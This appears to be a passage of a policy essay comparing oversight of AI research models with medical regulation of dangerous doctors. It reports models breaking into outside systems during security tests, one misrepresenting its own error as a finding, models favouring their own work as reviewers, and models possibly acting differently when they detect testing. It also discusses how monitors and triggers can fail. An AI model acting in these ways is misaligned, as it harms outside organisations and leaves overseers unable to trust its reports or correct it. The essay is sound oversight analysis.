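In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

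A risk that is low because a model lacks ability will not stay low as the model improves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The reassurance in METR's October review will therefore stop being valid at some point, but nobody knows exactly when.

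Anthropic's own incidents give some idea of how long it can take to notice a problem. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three cases and disclosed them on July 30. The search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth case, from January, and Anthropic found that set in August while gathering files to share with METR.

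The company therefore took about seven months to notice the fourth case, and did so partly because an outsider was going to look. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), mentions a longer lapse, an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter). That gap was relevant to the company's estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons.

Both failures left concrete evidence, but an error in a safety argument may leave none. Carlsmith separates research that people can check by experiment or proof from conceptual research, which they can check only by thinking about it. He expects good progress on the first kind and worries about the second, where experts have a poor record of agreeing.

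When people can't check work directly, they rely on what they know about whoever produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of a manager who can catch an employee's honest programming mistakes but not the ones the employee hides on purpose. The manager's review still works if there is separate evidence that the employee is honest. Patients and officials judged Harold Shipman by his reputation, so such evidence has to be better than familiarity and a pleasant manner.

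Even an experiment can mislead a reader who sees only the results. The research group Epoch AI gives models the same tasks as its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study in which it allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish their answers, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. People who knew the work could recognize this as a beginner's error, but a reader who saw only a confident summary probably could not.

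### Triggers that the developer can't move

A trigger is a rule, set in advance, for what evidence will lead to what restriction. For example, a developer might promise that if a model misreports results in two safety studies within a month, people will check all its safety work in full until they find the cause. The statisticians who reanalyzed Shipman's death rates likewise had to choose a threshold before they could say when an alarm would have sounded.

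An agreed threshold works only if people can tell whether a model has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but disagreed with the company about whether the models had crossed the early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR thought they plausibly already had.

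The company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the one METR reviewed, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. An update can make sense. According to the security blog, Anthropic's best tests based on research tasks had become too easy for its models, and a test that every model passes is useless as a trigger. But a threshold does little to constrain a company that can move it while judging its own models against it.

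Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a broader complaint from the critic Nathan Calvin, who says the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Amodei has a point, because the science is immature. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the tests. A rigid trigger based on a bad test could stop a safe model or let a dangerous one through.

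A reasonable compromise would let the developer revise a trigger only for models it has not yet tested, and only if an outside reviewer agrees. Wherever possible, the triggers should also be based on countable events, such as misreported results or actions taken without permission. If Washington's medical commission had had such a rule for repeated complaints, someone would have had to read Mulholland's files together.

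### A reviewer the developer doesn't control

METR wrote its October review entirely from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR had much more access for a later review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

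That may well be true, and METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check how it reached them. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second reader would help most with evidence of that kind.

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them.

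Gyges is right about authority. A bank supervisor has a legal mandate, while METR can only publish, and until now only on terms Anthropic agreed to. METR is less like a medical board than like a surgeon whom a hospital invites to review a colleague. When Martin Lee watched Paterson operate and reported back, the hospital trust did very little.

But METR has criticized Anthropic. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the company's February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. An honest adviser without power is still useful, because somebody with power may read the advice.

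The developer's explanations need an outside check as much as its data does. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. The misconfiguration was real, and Shipman's notes were thin, but in both cases people accepted an innocent explanation before ruling out the more serious one.

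*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about using AI systems as the independent reviewers. None of the six models in that November test met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. A reviewer with that preference would tend to approve research that resembles its own, and would be worst at noticing the faults it shares with the author.

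Epoch AI's tasks were its own office work, not safety research, and people overrate their own work too. Still, Anthropic's risk report already includes a section where Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from Claude. This takes little effort and may catch mistakes, but it shouldn't count as a second opinion.

### Restricting first

Whether to restrict an AI system before it is proven unreliable depends on how much would be lost by each possible mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the system is unreliable, *h* the loss from leaving an unreliable system at work, and *c* the loss from restricting a reliable one. Restricting the system leads to a smaller average loss when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (*c* + *h*).

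If restricting a good system does as much harm as leaving a bad one at work, the threshold for restriction is 50 percent, the same as the medical boards' preponderance standard. If leaving a bad system at work does nine times as much harm (an invented ratio), the threshold falls to 10 percent. Restricting a doctor does great personal harm that doesn't arise for an AI system, so much weaker evidence should usually be enough to restrict the system.

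People must also be able to enforce the restriction, as they could with Washington's order against Mulholland but not with the ban on one of Paterson's operations. Removing a model's access to the safety team's files and computers would be enforceable like the Mulholland order, while an order to "take more care" with safety research would have the same problem as the Paterson ban.

A developer could also restrict every new model for a fixed time, even with no sign of a fault. Testers would then have a chance to find problems before the model helped build its successor.

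A 30-day wait (a hypothetical length) would help with faults that show up quickly under deliberate testing, but it can't do much about faults that take months to find. If OpenAI's agent had been under such a wait when it broke into the Medicare portal, the wait would have ended about four weeks before OpenAI discovered the breach.

According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their models' training to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents in 2026. But each company made that decision itself and can reverse it on its own.

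### A record that survives a change of name

Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra for its October report, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra for its November report. If a restriction applied only to a named version, the developer could escape it within weeks, even unintentionally, by releasing the next version.

Anthropic claims in its risk report that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. By the same reasoning, a model's bad record should count against its successor. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, so neither a good nor a bad record is certain to carry over.

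After a serious fault, the developer should have to show what it changed before people trust the successor with the same work. British doctors who have been erased from the register similarly have to apply and make their case before they can return.

The record should list a model's known faults, the restrictions on it, and the models that helped to train or evaluate it. The last item matters because, under the plan's stages, a model may help to write its successor's safety case. If people lose trust in that model, they need to reopen the case too. The record should also be available to everyone who relies on it. Queensland's board registered Patel without the attachment to his Oregon certificate. Similarly, a company that builds a research product on another company's model would need to see that model's record.

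### What it costs to stop

The better AI systems get at research, the more output a company loses when it stops using them. Suppose, for illustration, that AI researchers produce twice as much as human researchers with the same computers. A company that went back to human researchers would lose half its output. If the AI researchers produced four times as much, it would lose three quarters.

The advantage will probably vary across parts of the work. Hong and colleagues found that models could generate promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments.

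A company would face strong pressure not to stop using AI, because it would fall further behind each month if its competitors kept using it. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's statement that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks.

A fallback has to be ready before it is needed. The easiest option is an older model, which OpenAI had ready when it rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o. But the older model may have the same fault, particularly if the fault went unnoticed for months. A competitor's model is less likely to have it, though the Pentagon found that approving and installing replacements took a long time.

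Human researchers are the most independent fallback, but they lose their skill if they never use it. Suppose a company always kept a tenth of its research computing under human direction. If the AI researchers were twice as productive, this reserve would reduce the company's total output by 5 percent. The loss could never exceed 10 percent, however good the AI became, because the AI would still have the other 90 percent of the computing. The human researchers couldn't take over all the work, but they would stay able to check the AI's results and restart the most important research without it.

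A company could also rehearse, by withdrawing its AI researchers for a few days and recording what stops.

### Going back over old work

AI systems have a large advantage over doctors on this requirement. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic published the result in early September, weeks after finding the fourth case. Paterson's two employers needed years to trace about 11,000 patients, and they missed some.

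A search like Anthropic's depends on having a recognizable sign to look for. A web address is easy to recognize, but no string of characters marks a badly designed experiment or a conclusion that goes further than the evidence. Claude was also reviewing other Claude models, so it might have justified their behavior in the same ways they would have. Anthropic tested the method on the four cases it already knew about, which gives some reassurance that it would catch similar cases but little that it would catch different ones.

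To make such a search possible for research, developers would need to label each result with the model that produced it and keep logs that the model can't edit, unlike the records Paterson wrote about his own patients. Reviewers should start with the results on which the most later work depends, and repeat the experiments instead of only rereading the write-ups.

The amount of checking grows quickly. Suppose 5 percent of the 13,200 exposed experiments were wrong, three later studies relied on each of those, and three more relied on each of the later ones. These numbers are invented. If none of the studies overlapped, somebody would have to check 8,580 results, including the 660 bad experiments.

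### People who report mistakes

Regulators learned about Duntsch from colleagues who chose to speak, and the GMC later investigated four of the doctors who had complained about Paterson. Employees at AI companies face a similar choice, because a report that stops a model could cost their employer a lot of money. They need a way to reach the outside reviewer without going through their managers, and legal protection from retaliation.

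Companies need some protection too, because anger at the company that discloses the most gives the others a reason not to look for problems. A regulator could be more lenient about incidents that a company reports promptly than about those it conceals. The protection should have exceptions, as the draft British bill on safety investigations did for crime, misconduct and continuing danger. The exception for continuing danger should cover an AI system that is still in use with a known fault.

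The same applies to AI systems. If a developer trains a model in a way that discourages it from reporting its own mistakes, the model may make just as many mistakes but report fewer of them.

### Where the comparison with doctors breaks down

A developer can restrict an AI system on a suspicion too weak to justify restricting a surgeon, and can repeat a test as often as it likes. If a fault appears in one task in 1,000, a tester who runs 3,000 suitable tasks has a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A surgeon who operates four times a week would take more than 14 years to perform 3,000 operations.

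This is a much better position than any medical board has been in, but it depends on the tests resembling real work, because people and models may behave differently when they know they are being watched. Paterson performed no banned operations on the day another surgeon observed him, and Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

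Other differences make AI systems harder to police. Unlike a bad surgeon, a flawed model can have many copies, all with the same flaws. If three independent reviewers each have a 10 percent chance of missing an error, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. If the three are copies of one model that tend to miss the same things, they may all miss it almost one time in ten. Clymer's varied population of simulations is meant to solve this problem, and how well it would work depends on how different the simulations really are.

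A research error, such as a flawed safety case, may also have no visible victim. Medical boards wait for complaints, a slow method that works only because there are injured patients and shocked colleagues to complain. The closest medical parallel is Paterson's needless surgery, which outcome figures never revealed. Someone would therefore have to check a random sample of the AI's research, including work that nobody doubts.

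At present, the company that profits from an AI researcher, and may need it to keep up with competitors, is usually also the one that decides when to withdraw it. Paterson's hospitals profited from his operations too, but the GMC, which regulated him, did not. Amodei can fairly answer a charge of bad faith by pointing out that Anthropic has made several expensive decisions for safety, including delaying a model. But the conflict of interest remains. A hospital that had given up profit for safety would still be the wrong body to decide whether its most profitable surgeon should keep a license.
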